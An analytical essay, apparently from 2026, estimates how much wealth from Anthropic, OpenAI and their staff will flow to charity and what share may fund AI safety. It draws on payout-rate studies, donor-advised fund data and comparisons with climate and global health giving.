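Leopold Aschenbrenner is a more plausible donor. He worked for FTX's charitable fund and on OpenAI's safety research before starting Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI progress and managed more than $1.5 billion by mid-2025. His giving plans are not publicly known.

### Foundations that pooled money for AI's social effects

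In October 2025, ten American foundations launched a coalition called Humanity AI and committed $500 million over five years. Its members include the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, whose money came from cars, insurance and eBay rather than AI.

The commitment averages $100 million a year across democracy, education, culture, work and security. Only security overlaps much with AI safety. If each area got an equal share, security would receive about $20 million a year, roughly what Schmidt Sciences is expected to spend on AI safety in 2026. Some of the money may replace grants the members would have made separately.

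### Whether these donors could close the gap

The wealth figures for Musk, Huang and Google's founders are from late 2025, and those for the others are from 2026.

| Donor | Wealth | Charitable vehicle | Latest known yearly giving | Known AI safety giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | About $10bn, plus an Anthropic stake already in a nonprofit | Good Ventures, through Coefficient | Over $1bn in 2025, including other donors | $351m in 2025; over $1bn expected in 2026 |
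| Tallinn | About $18bn | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m in 2025 | About $30m in 2025 |
| Macroscopic | Unknown | Its own grants | $100m planned for 2026 | About $30m in 2025 |
| Schmidt | Tens of billions | Schmidt Sciences | Unknown | $10m in 2025; about $20m expected in 2026 |
| OpenAI staff | Unknown | Personal accounts | Unknown | Unknown |
| Musk | Over $600bn | Musk Foundation | $474m in 2024 | $10m in 2015 |
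| Huang | Over $150bn | Family foundation and a donor-advised fund | Unknown | None known |
| Brin | Over $200bn | Catalyst4 and a family foundation | $700m of stock in 2025, mostly to his own nonprofits | None known |
| Page | Over $200bn | Family foundation and donor-advised funds | Unknown | None known |
| Oseary and Kutcher | Part of a $7.9bn stake held by their firm | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
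| Humanity AI | Not from AI | Pooled fund and members' grants | $100m a year planned | Perhaps $20m a year |

The four donors with a record will probably give AI safety a little over $1.1 billion in 2026, nearly all of it through Coefficient. That is less than a fifth of the $6 billion that foundations give to climate. If Tallinn and the couple's nonprofit, with a $5 billion stake, both gave at Moskovitz's rate, the total would rise to about $4.4 billion, which is still less than climate receives. Nearly all of the increase would come from Anthropic stock.

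Without money from Anthropic or OpenAI, the gap could close only if Musk, Huang, Page or Brin gave far more to AI safety. Half a percent of their combined wealth each year would nearly match foundation climate giving, as would 1% of Musk's alone. Nothing in their recent giving suggests that they will give this much. Brin is the only one of the four known to be making large gifts to either field, and his go to climate.

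## How fast pledged wealth becomes grants

Ransohoff's forecast of $37 billion a year depends on donors granting 10% of their charitable money each year. The record of earlier donors suggests that about 5% is more likely for the AI fortunes as a whole, and that 10% is near the top of the plausible range.

Studies of how much rich people give mostly measure the money they put into foundations, donor-advised funds (DAFs) and other charitable vehicles as a share of their total wealth. Payout studies measure grants as a share of what those vehicles already hold, and payout rates are much higher.

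### What the very rich give

Reich's 1% to 1.5% a year and Allardice's 1.2% were both remarks made without supporting data. Alex Johnston, who advises wealthy donors, gave a lower figure in Fortune and showed where it came from. Ultra-high-net-worth Americans, usually defined as those with more than $30 million, give about $85 billion a year in total. That total stayed flat while their combined wealth grew from $11.3 trillion in 2020 to $17.1 trillion in 2023, so their rate of giving fell from about 0.75% to 0.5%. The same could easily happen to people whose AI stock rises in value.

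Even the most generous billionaires have usually taken decades to give away much of their wealth. Fortune (2026) cites estimates that George Soros has given away 76% of his wealth and Warren Buffett 30%, but Soros has been giving since 1984.

*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed record of billionaires' promises. It is a study for the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that campaigns for higher taxes on wealth. Signers of the Giving Pledge promise to give away at least half of their fortunes. The study measures progress as each signer's gifts divided by the sum of those gifts and the signer's remaining wealth. Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, had reached half. They had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given 62%.

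The pledge lets signers wait until they die to give, so most living signers haven't broken it. Signers who have died are a fairer test. Of the 22 Americans among them, 8 gave at least half their wealth, during their lives or through their estates. Some of the other estates are still being settled.

The original signers in the study have given about $206 billion in total, which is roughly $14 billion a year even if they gave all of it after 2010. The 32 signers who are still billionaires own $908 billion, almost four times what they had in 2010. By a rough estimate, the group gave 2% to 3% of its average wealth each year over the period. About 80% of the money went to private foundations instead of working charities.

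These figures are approximate. The researchers relied on public announcements and press reports, which miss anonymous gifts, and some of their totals conflict. They put the wealth of all 22 dead signers at $43.4 billion, but that of the 14 original signers among them at $59 billion.

Collins and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for Ransohoff's side. In 2023, the 44 foundations set up by living original signers held $120 billion and had a median payout of 9.2%. These donors were slow to give away their fortunes, but their foundations then paid out the money at close to her 10%.

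### What foundations pay out

On average, US private foundations pay out more than the required 5%. *Philanthropy's best kept secret* (Arcot, 2026) puts the average closer to 7%, and Chariot, which sells technology for charitable giving, puts it at 8.1%.

Foundations with at least $1 billion tend to pay out less than that, with a median between 4.6% and 5.4% in every year from 2015 to 2021. Inside Philanthropy's *Many Large Private Foundations Fail to Pay Out 5% of Assets* describes an analysis of 40 foundations' tax forms, which averaged payouts over five years. A foundation can legally fall below 5% in one year and catch up later. Payouts also include salaries, travel and other running costs. Grants typically make up 90% to 95% of the total, so a foundation that reports a 5% payout may grant only about 4.6%.

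Two exceptions are the Gates Foundation, which paid out 11%, and the Walton Family Foundation, which paid out 12.2%, according to older figures in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *As Foundation Assets Balloon, Their Giving Needs to Catch Up Now*. Buffett had required the Gates Foundation to spend the value of his yearly gifts on top of its normal 5%, which helps explain its high rate.

Established foundations don't speed up their giving much, even in what they consider an emergency. The MacArthur Foundation had budgeted $457 million for 2025, a 5% payout. When the US government cut its support for social programmes that year, the foundation promised to pay out at least 6% for two years, according to its *Transparency for Accountability*.

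### What donor-advised funds pay out

The DAF industry reports much higher rates. Donors granted $64.9 billion from DAFs in fiscal year 2024, a payout of 25.3%, according to an industry-wide report quoted on TaxProf Blog. But that rate is too high for Ransohoff's purpose because of how the industry calculates it.

The industry divides the year's grants by the assets at the start of the year. Andreoni and Madoff (2020), in *Calculating DAF Payout and What We Learn When We Do It Correctly*, show what can go wrong. Suppose one donor has $10,000 in her account, grants nothing and ends the year with $11,000. Another opens an account, puts in $100,000 and grants it all the same day. Together they have granted $100,000 from starting assets of $10,000, so the industry's formula gives a payout of 1,000%. Andreoni and Madoff instead divide grants by all the money that was available during the year:

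payout rate = grants ÷ (assets at the end of the year + grants)

That gives 90% for the two donors. For all DAFs, it gives 14.7% instead of 22.4% in 2017, and 16.6% in 2024. The 2024 figure is still a little high, because sponsors (the organisations that run DAFs) count transfers between DAFs as grants. The lower figure suits AI donors better, since many of them will make one very large deposit and then decide slowly what to do with it.

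An overall payout rate also hides the idle accounts that worry Reich. The DAF Research Collaborative's *The National Study on Donor Advised Funds* (2024) looked at individual accounts over three years. The mean payout was 18% a year, but the median was 9%, and 22% of accounts made no grants in that period. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *National Study on Donor Advised Funds*, 111 programmes volunteered data on more than 50,000 accounts. That is a small share of the industry's more than 3 million accounts, and sponsors with a lot of idle money had less reason to take part.

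New DAF accounts can make grants quickly. Of those opened in 2017, 42% had granted their whole opening deposit by the end of 2020, and another 22% had granted at least half, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Biggest Donor-Advised Funds Are Slower to Distribute Assets, Study Finds*. But most DAFs are small, and the average account held about $92,000 in 2024. If current staff made all of Anthropic's employee pledges, the average participant's account would hold about $26 million after the company's match, almost 300 times as much.

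Donor-advised fund accounts of more than $1 million have a lower median payout than small ones, according to DePaul University's *New data reveals the giving patterns underlying the growth of donor-advised funds*. But they supplied 86% of the increase in grants between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic began. So donors with large accounts can give faster in a crisis, even if they normally give slowly.

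### Which record fits which AI money

The best guide to how fast the co-founders' pledge will become grants is how fast other rich people have given. If the founders gave 1.2% of their total wealth each year, they would give about $1.8 billion a year, which is 1.5% of the 80% they have pledged.

DAF payouts are the guide for employees' accounts, though stock that employees have only promised will take longer to reach charities.

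The OpenAI Foundation most resembles a very large private foundation, but it currently aims to spend a far smaller share of its assets than even slow-spending foundations do.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has few precedents. The closest may be the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan also set up as an LLC with no required payout.

### How quickly earlier windfalls reached charities

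| Donor | When the money became available | First large grants | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Facebook's listing, 2012 | $25m to GiveDirectly, 2015 | 3 years |
| Zuckerberg and Chan | Facebook's listing, 2012 | A $3bn, ten-year science programme, announced in 2016 | 4 years |
| MacKenzie Scott | Divorce settlement, 2019 | $1.7bn, announced in July 2020 | 1 year |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | FTX founded, 2019 | Over $130m from the Future Fund, first half of 2022 | 3 years |

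The delays depend on what counts as large. Zuckerberg, for instance, had promised $100 million to schools in Newark in 2010, before Facebook listed.

Technology founders used to start giving long after their companies listed, often in retirement. Transformer credits Moskovitz and Zuckerberg with changing this by starting while they were still building companies. Moskovitz and Tuna founded Good Ventures in 2011, a year before Facebook listed, but spent several years researching causes before making many large grants. Coefficient did not direct more than $1 billion in a single year until 2025, 13 years after the listing.

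Zuckerberg and Chan gave about $1.5 billion of Facebook stock to a community foundation in 2012 and 2013, well before they granted most of the money. In 2015 they launched the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and promised it 99% of their Facebook shares over their lifetimes. But their wealth has grown more than fortyfold since 2010, far outpacing their giving.

MacKenzie Scott received her Amazon shares in 2019 and had given away nearly $6 billion by the end of 2020. She managed this with a small team of advisers by making large, unrestricted gifts to hundreds of established organisations. An AI donor could copy her method in global health or education, where there are plenty of such organisations, but it would be harder in AI safety.

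Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund is the closest precedent for giving driven by fear of AI. It opened in February 2022 and committed more than $130 million within five months, partly by letting outside experts choose grants. This was less than 1% of Bankman-Fried's fortune, then thought to exceed $20 billion. That November, FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and groups lost promised grants they had planned around. Some groups that had already been paid later had to return the money.

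*What if the third wave is a puddle?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes "eerie similarities" between the expectations of 2022 and those of 2026. The comparison is weak in one respect, because FTX's founder committed fraud, while Anthropic has a real product and its staff earned their shares legitimately. Jeff Kaufman, who runs SecureBio's detection work, told Transformer that nobody could claw back donations from those shares even if the AI industry collapsed. But charities again depend on the value of one or two companies, and a crash would destroy any money that donors hadn't yet given or moved into other investments.

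### Whether AI donors will hurry

The main argument for expecting a faster pace is that many AI donors think the next few years are decisive. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a dollar given in 2026 can achieve things that a dollar given in 2028 can't. Opportunities to shape AI policy pass, new researchers need training before they are useful, and organisations take years to earn policymakers' trust.

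These are good reasons for donors to give early, but donors may not act on them. The same essay predicts that the new money will arrive more slowly than people expect. It says the Future of Life Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for a decade, reportedly holds several hundred million dollars and paid out only about $30 million in 2025. If its assets are between $300 million and $600 million, it paid out 5% to 10% of them, a rate no higher than that of many ordinary foundations.

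A belief that AI will soon transform the world can even be a reason to delay giving. Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and Tom Davidson argue this in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* The "intelligence explosion" is a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI itself. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that AI workers could let charities expand without having to recruit people. A donor who waits could therefore have far more money and do more with each dollar.

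MacAskill has suggested that a large donor might give only 5% of her charitable budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from August 2026, proposes 30% to 50%. Averaged over the period from the reply's publication to the end of 2029, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% a year and the reply's is 9% to 15%. Both sides expect AI to transform the world soon, but their payout rates differ by at least a factor of six.

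The reply's best argument is that other future donors already own AI stock. Suppose a donor could supply half of a field's funding this year with $1 billion. If she waits until her investment has grown tenfold, other donors' investments will have grown too, and her $10 billion may be 1% of a trillion dollars a year, giving her less influence than $1 billion would now. Another of its arguments is that organisations need time to learn, and more money later can't replace that time. MacAskill worries that this could defeat his argument.

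I would expect the case for giving early to persuade more AI safety donors, because money for preventing a disaster is worthless after it.

Donors have so far given at different rates. Moskovitz and Tuna are giving at about 16% a year, while Tallinn gave about 0.2%. Tallinn is at least as worried about AI as they are, but he held mostly stock he couldn't easily sell.

Several practical pressures favour delay:

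- **Busy careers.** Most of the new donors still have demanding jobs, and Kat Rosqueta, who directs a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that technology workers rarely have time to understand the problems they might fund. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes people who suddenly become rich, get conflicting advice from lawyers, financial advisers and colleagues, and retreat.
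- **Faith in the stock.** When Anthropic let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares early in 2026, would-be buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers. Prices can also fall: *Most donors get risk wrong* notes that semiconductor and AI hardware stocks lost more than $1 trillion in July. But a donor who fears a crash can move her shares into a DAF and sell them there without paying tax, so fear speeds up commitments more than grants.
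- **Taxes.** Berger pointed out in the Asterisk debate that people who donate stock avoid capital gains tax on its growth. Employees who sell a lot of shares in 2027 will want deductions that year, which is a strong reason to fill a DAF quickly. They get no further tax benefit from emptying it. The founders have a reason to spread their gifts out, because US law caps the deduction for donated stock at a fraction of the donor's yearly income.
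- **Revocable pledges.** The founders can postpone their gifts indefinitely without breaking a legal promise. David Callahan of Inside Philanthropy expects them to follow through eventually, since they could hardly spend such sums on themselves or their children. "Eventually" is compatible with a very low payout rate in the next ten years.

### A low, middle and high rate

The table gives each pool its own rate. It uses 23 November prices for Anthropic and Ransohoff's May figure for the OpenAI Foundation. It describes a typical year once donors can give most of their stock (from about 2028).

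| Pool | Value | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220bn | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $118bn | 1.5% | 3% | 10% |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Employee pledges and match | $70bn | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| Yearly grants, all causes | | $8bn | $22bn | $49bn |
| Share of the whole $482bn | | 1.7% | 4.6% | 10.1% |

In round numbers, the low rate is 2%, the middle 5% and the high 10%.

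The low case assumes that the founders give like other very rich people, that the two institutions spend little because nothing forces them to spend more, and that many employees leave their accounts idle. Even this case would require the OpenAI Foundation to double its current target.

In the middle case, the founders give at about the rate of the original Giving Pledge signers. The OpenAI Foundation spends at a rate roughly halfway between its current one and the 5% required of private foundations, and employees' donor-advised funds (DAFs) pay out at a rate between the median DAF's and the industry-wide rate. This case is the most likely of the three, but it assumes more urgency than most rich donors have shown, because the Pledge signers' rate mostly measures gifts to their own foundations.

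The high case requires the founders to give as Scott and Feeney did, and the OpenAI Foundation to spend about $15 billion a year, more than any foundation spends now. This is possible if donors act on their fears about AI. For this mix of money, 10% is optimistic, though Ransohoff called it conservative.

Donors will probably give at a lower rate in the first years than they eventually reach. Earlier donors took one to four years to start making large grants. If Anthropic's donors take as long after the listing, their large grants will start between late 2027 and late 2030.

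## How much of the money donors will direct to AI safety

At the middle payout rates, the AI fortunes would produce about $22 billion of grants a year. About 15% of that will probably go to AI safety as the field's main funders define it. The share roughly doubles if AI safety also includes biosecurity, cyber defence, and research on what AI does to jobs and children. Both shares are judgements, because few of the new donors have said what they will fund.

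### What Anthropic's founders have said

Anthropic founders Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei were discussing how to give money well long before they had much of it. Pollard reports that Kaplan, the chief science officer, recalls a car ride they spent as doctoral students debating which charitable causes could do the most good. In 2010, Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about his donation for the previous year. Olson quotes his view that an adult's death is "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death", which matters mostly when choosing between health charities.

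Transformer found closer ties between Anthropic and effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, co-founded GiveWell and the organisation that became Coefficient Giving. Ben Mann, another Anthropic co-founder, published a post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities.

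These ties suggest that the founders take giving seriously, but they are weaker evidence that the founders will fund AI safety, which is only one of effective altruism's causes. The Amodeis have also since distanced themselves from the movement. They have a political reason to keep doing so, because the Trump White House has attacked the movement and Anthropic's links to it. A founder who wanted to avoid that fight could choose causes with broader appeal, such as the children's savings accounts that at least one founder reportedly plans to support.

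When Amodei announced the founders' pledge in January, he stressed the danger of inequality. According to Fortune, he said Elon Musk's wealth of nearly $700 billion already exceeded John D. Rockefeller's at its height, before most of AI's economic effects had arrived. A founder who gives away 80% of his stock to reduce inequality might fund cash transfers or research on taxation rather than AI safety.

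Anthropic's founders care enough about AI safety to have built a company around it, but they may think the company's research already covers much of what they would otherwise fund.

### What employees have done

Woo (2026) wrote in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that it was unclear how many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI favour effective altruist causes.

Karnofsky led the work on Anthropic's latest safety policy, which recommends that independent bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic review AI companies' safety claims. He noted that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations to such reviewers. His comment is useful evidence because he knows both the staff and the field well and had little reason to exaggerate a complication for his own policy.

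The few publicly known gifts did not go to AI safety organizations. Before the listing, the Wild Animal Initiative had received a few five-figure donations from Anthropic researchers. By Transformer's count, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 by March to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom AI safety advocates support.

This record is a poor sample of donors' giving. US law requires campaigns to disclose their donors, and a small charity has good reason to tell a journalist about new supporters, but a gift from a donor-advised fund to a safety laboratory can stay anonymous. AI safety gifts could be much larger than the recorded ones without outsiders knowing.

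Committed effective altruists also have a reason to fund something else. They look for causes that are important, tractable and neglected, and AI safety becomes less neglected as money arrives. An employee who expects hundreds of her colleagues to fund AI safety might decide that her money would do more good in animal welfare or malaria prevention. If many employees reason this way, AI safety will get less money than their stated concern about AI would suggest.

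Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and critic of effective altruism, would prefer AI company employees to give within the field they know. He told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" if they used the money to improve their own industry. Many employees will probably find this appealing, since they can judge an AI safety project more easily than a vaccination programme.

### Published guesses

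*Live models & dashboards of anticipated ~AI-wealth going to ~EA* by The Unjournal (bot) and david_reinstein (2026) introduced one of the few public models that compare causes. In October, the model's median estimate was that AI wealth would provide $0.83 billion for AI safety and effective altruism and $0.54 billion for global health by the end of 2027.

At those medians, AI safety and effective altruism would receive about 60% of the combined sum. That figure can't be used as AI safety's share of donations, because the category includes more than AI safety and the comparison omits medicine, education, jobs and everything else donors might choose. The two ranges also overlap almost completely, at $0.16 billion to $3.0 billion and $0.16 billion to $2.8 billion. AI tools produced most of the model, and people made some corrections.

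One adviser to donors published rougher guesses this year that covered Anthropic alone. They imply that AI safety projects the adviser thinks worthwhile will receive about a fifth of the stock that founders have pledged and about the same share of what employees have pledged. The share for all AI safety work would be higher. The adviser warned readers not to rely on the numbers.

Other guesses are about "longtermist" causes, which aim to improve the distant future. AI safety is usually the largest, but the others include preventing pandemics and nuclear war, and building the effective altruism movement. A forecast that 30% of the money will go to longtermist causes therefore implies less than 30% for AI safety.

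Coefficient Giving has a strong interest in getting this forecast right but has not published a number. Its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes future funding for global health as the product of three very uncertain values: what the assets are worth, how much of them will go to philanthropy soon, and what share of that will go to global health. Coefficient Giving thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero.

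Existing donors' giving is a better guide than any of the guesses. Coefficient directed about a third of its 2025 funding to AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of that year's round to AI. Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Jaan Tallinn, who supply most of that money, were worried about AI long before most people. So a larger and more varied group of donors will probably give AI safety a smaller share than Coefficient does.

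### The pull of other causes

Global health has the strongest claim on donors who think like effective altruists. In July, Coefficient raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which nearly doubles what it had committed to them over the previous decade. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026) puts GiveWell's 2025 grants at $418 million. GiveWell expected its grants to approach or pass $1 billion this year and is preparing for several times that amount.

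The largest grant Coefficient Giving has announced also went to health. It put $212 million towards a $276 million grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and GiveWell paid the rest. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million.

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives several reasons for the increase, and two of them apply to other AI donors. Health programmes can absorb a lot of money with little extra work for the funder. There may also be less need for aid once AI has made the world richer, as Reich argued about charity in general. A donor who expects AI to transform the world can therefore still conclude that she should buy bed nets this year.

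The Center for Global Development (CGD) has listed in detail what AI donors could fund. CGD's *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively* proposes the first four programmes below that aren't already under way, and CGD suggests the health budget support in a separate piece.

| Cause | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's recommendations | $1bn in 2026 | Committed by Coefficient |
| Cash transfers through GiveDirectly | $1.4bn within a few years, up from about $100m in 2024 | Proposed |
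| Livestock, cash and coaching for very poor households | $13bn, once | Proposed |
| Malaria vaccination | $4–5bn by 2030 | Proposed |
| Treatment of severe malnutrition in children | $450m a year | Proposed |
| Health budgets of the poorest countries | $2.5bn a year | Proposed |
| Farmed animal welfare | An extra $300–600m a year | Hoped for |
| Savings accounts for American children | $6bn from Michael Dell, $10bn from Elon Musk | Promised |

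These proposals don't show that donors will choose global health, and CGD acknowledges that its writers have worked closely with some of the organisations they recommend.

Animal welfare charities could become several times larger without noticeably reducing what is left for AI safety. Charity leaders told Woo that the $300 million a year now going to farmed animals could double or triple. Even if it tripled, the increase would be less than 3% of $22 billion. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which gives seafood producers machines to stun shrimp before slaughter, thinks it could use $5 million to $10 million.

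Savings accounts for children are a more serious rival because they can take any amount of money and need few staff. In the Asterisk debate, Rob Reich praised Dell's $6 billion commitment to such accounts as an experiment worth running. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) reports that Musk has promised $10 billion in shares to American children. That is about 18 times what AI safety received from all donors in 2025. Neither Dell nor Musk made his fortune mainly from AI, but AI donors who want a simple and popular way to spread wealth could copy them.

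### How advisers and pooled funds steer donors

Most employees have little time to compare charities, so many will ask someone else to choose. For example, an engineer with $20 million in a donor-advised fund could send some of it to one of Coefficient's pooled funds, which are for donors giving more than $250,000 a year. She would pick a cause, such as AI safety or animal welfare, and Coefficient's staff would find the projects and decide how much each should get.

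If she chose another adviser, she would also be choosing a cause. GiveWell would send her money to global health, and Longview Philanthropy would direct it towards reducing risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The first organisation she happens to trust could determine what share of her giving goes to AI safety for years.

Tuna faced the same problem when she and Moskovitz began giving. She told Stanford PACS that "there was really no infrastructure for donors like us", and that most people advised them to follow their passions. They worked with GiveWell on the project that became Coefficient, and always intended its research to be available to other donors.

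Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly told Woo that much of the new money reaching charities would probably pass through Coefficient, GiveWell, Longview and similar organisations. Berger's estimate of well under half is compatible with this, because his total includes the OpenAI Foundation, which holds half the money. If 30% of the total followed outside advice, that would equal 60% of the money outside the foundation.

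Advisers are rarely neutral about causes. Allardice and David Goldberg of Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, wrote in Fortune that they advise philanthropically minded people in technology, and Allardice runs a charity that would benefit from the new money. This year Coefficient is offering between $200,000 and more than $50 million each to people who want to start or expand funds for particular problems in global health and wellbeing. It hopes each fund could eventually take at least $100 million from other donors.

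AI safety has pooled funds too. Besides Coefficient and Longview, Transformer lists the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as places where large donors can get advice or join a fund. CGD warns that the intermediaries these donors trust would need to grow five- to tenfold to handle the expected money. If AI safety advisers grow more slowly than health advisers, undecided donors may fund health simply because health advisers have time to answer their questions.

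### What counts as AI safety

The narrow definition used here covers work to make AI systems safe and keep them under control: alignment research, testing, securing models against theft, policy, and training people in these areas. The broad definition adds defences against AI-assisted attacks, and research and policy on other large-scale harms from AI.

| Type of giving | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
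| Alignment, testing, model security, safety policy | Yes | Yes |
| Biosecurity and cyber defence | No | Yes |
| Research and policy on AI and jobs | No | Yes |
| Payments or retraining for workers who lose jobs to AI | No | No |
| Research and policy on chatbots and children | No | Yes |
| AI for medicine or public services | No | No |
| Election campaigns | No | No |

Biosecurity, including the OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio, comes closest to meeting the narrow definition but falls outside it because most biosecurity work isn't specific to AI.

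Spending on job losses is harder to classify because the same programme can study the problem and relieve it. Research on preventing mass unemployment belongs in the broad definition. Paying people who have already lost their jobs is closer to what climate funders call adaptation, which ClimateWorks leaves out of its climate total. Excluding such payments keeps the comparison fair and prevents one enormous cash programme from appearing to close the gap. The exclusion could matter a great deal because Anthropic may use its Public Benefit Fund for these payments.

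Work on chatbots and children counts as broad AI safety when its purpose is to reduce harm. That would include a grant to study whether chatbots encourage self-harm, but not a grant for an AI tutor.

Using AI to find drugs may save many lives without making AI safer. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a plan by the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others to spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, parole officers and social workers. These tools may also help people without making AI safer.

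Political giving is hard to classify because it can have the same aims as AI safety policy groups. Public First Action, for example, supports candidates who favour AI safety regulation. When Anthropic donated to the group, it argued that rules requiring AI companies to be transparent were no longer enough, and that candidates should propose measures to reduce the risks. But counting Anthropic's $40 million as AI safety funding would mean adding climate campaigners' political spending to the climate total, and it would raise the 2025 AI safety total by only 7%.

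Campaigns compete with charities for only some of the employees' money. US law bars charities, including DAFs, from supporting candidates, so employees who think elections matter more than research will have to fund campaigns with stock they haven't moved into a DAF.

### A narrow and a broad share

The table below estimates the share of each pool's grants that will go to AI safety. The last row averages these shares, weighted by each pool's yearly grants at the middle payout rates. It excludes Moskovitz, Tuna, Tallinn and other donors who already fund AI safety.

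| Pool | Narrow: low | Narrow: middle | Narrow: high | Broad: low | Broad: middle | Broad: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 2% | 5% | 15% | 15% | 35% | 55% |
| Anthropic co-founders | 5% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0% | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Employee pledges and match | 10% | 25% | 45% | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| All four | 5% | 15% | 31% | 13% | 32% | 56% |

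For the OpenAI Foundation, the middle estimate of the narrow share is 5%, which is probably the share that model safety has received so far. The high estimate of the broad share is about 55%, the portion of the money announced since March that is for the foundation's resilience and jobs programmes. The middle estimate of the broad share is lower because some of the jobs money will help workers directly and health spending may grow faster than the rest.

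The middle estimate of the share of the founders' giving that will go to AI safety, narrowly defined, is 20%, in line with the adviser's guess. Their history with AI safety could justify an estimate of 40%, while Amodei's emphasis on inequality could lower it to 5%. Money they give to reduce inequality would count under the broad definition if it paid for research or policy work on AI's economic effects, but not if it paid for cash transfers.

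Anthropic has named jobs as an example of what its fund might support and plans to keep safety research inside the company, so the share of the fund going to AI safety in the narrow sense could be zero. The high figure assumes that the fund also decides to support outside researchers and testers, perhaps because people trust their findings more than the company's own.

Employees have the highest estimated shares of giving to AI safety because of their links to the AI safety community. The middle figure of 25% is below Coefficient's one third because some employees will have no interest in effective altruism and others will prefer its other causes. The high figure of 45% assumes that employees care more about AI safety than Coefficient does, but it is still well below the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 86%. At the low figure of 10%, most employees would be giving to health, animals, local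 charities or their old universities.

Employees' choices affect AI safety funding far more than the size of their pool suggests. Their pledges and the match make up about 15% of the four pools' value but provide over 60% of the narrow AI safety money in the middle case, because employees give faster and care more about the subject. If employees raised the share of their giving that goes to narrow AI safety from 25% to 45%, the share across all four pools would rise from 15% to about 23%. If the OpenAI Foundation tripled its share from 5% to 15%, the overall share would rise only to 18%.

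If we use the low or high payout rate for every pool and keep the middle safety shares, the overall narrow share changes by no more than about two percentage points. But payout rates and safety shares will probably rise and fall together. Donors who think AI could soon cause a catastrophe have a reason to give quickly and to give to AI safety, and those who lose that fear have less reason to do either. This makes very large and very small totals for AI safety more likely than if payout rates and safety shares were unrelated.

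## Whether AI safety groups can spend the money, and will take it

The AI fortunes would add about $3.3 billion a year to AI safety giving on the middle estimates, and about $15 billion on the high ones. Funders gave the field roughly $1.3 billion in 2026, so safety groups would have to more than triple their spending to use even the middle amount. They could probably do that by 2029 or 2030. They couldn't use all of the high amount until at least 2032, unless donors spend much of it on computing power.

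### What $10 billion a year would buy

About 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. About 860 of them worked outside AI companies and government bodies such as the European AI Office. The count relied partly on guesses about each organisation's staff. It missed academics who do safety research under another name, and it may include people at broad institutes who mostly study other things.

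If each researcher costs $500,000 a year, including salary, computing power and a share of managers and offices, $10 billion would employ 20,000 people, 18 times the 2025 count. Most senior machine learning researchers at the leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $1 million. If safety groups had to compete with that pay, each researcher might cost $1 million, and $10 billion would employ 10,000.

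Technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. At that rate, the whole field would take 15 years to grow from 1,100 people to 20,000. Recent growth looks faster. An earlier count found 400 people in 2022, which implies growth of 40% a year since then. Some of that increase may be people the earlier count missed. At 40% a year, the field would take almost nine years to reach 20,000.

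Funding has grown faster than staff. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, estimates that AI safety nonprofits will receive about $1.6 billion this year and that the sum has recently grown by about 60% a year. Some of that money pays for higher salaries rather than more staff.

Chuzeville's model gives the most pessimistic forecast of how much money the field can use. In its base case, donors want to give $6.84 billion in 2028, but safety groups can responsibly use only $0.92 billion. The unused money adds up to about $20 billion by the end of 2032, and the field catches up in 2033.

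A delay of this kind is plausible, but the model's starting point is too low. It starts at $0.92 billion in 2026 because it defines the field very narrowly, and funders are already giving more than that. After 2028, the field's capacity in the model grows by about 50% a year. If capacity started at $1.3 billion in 2026 and grew at that rate, the field could use the full $6.84 billion in 2031, two years earlier than in the model.

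### What funders say is scarce

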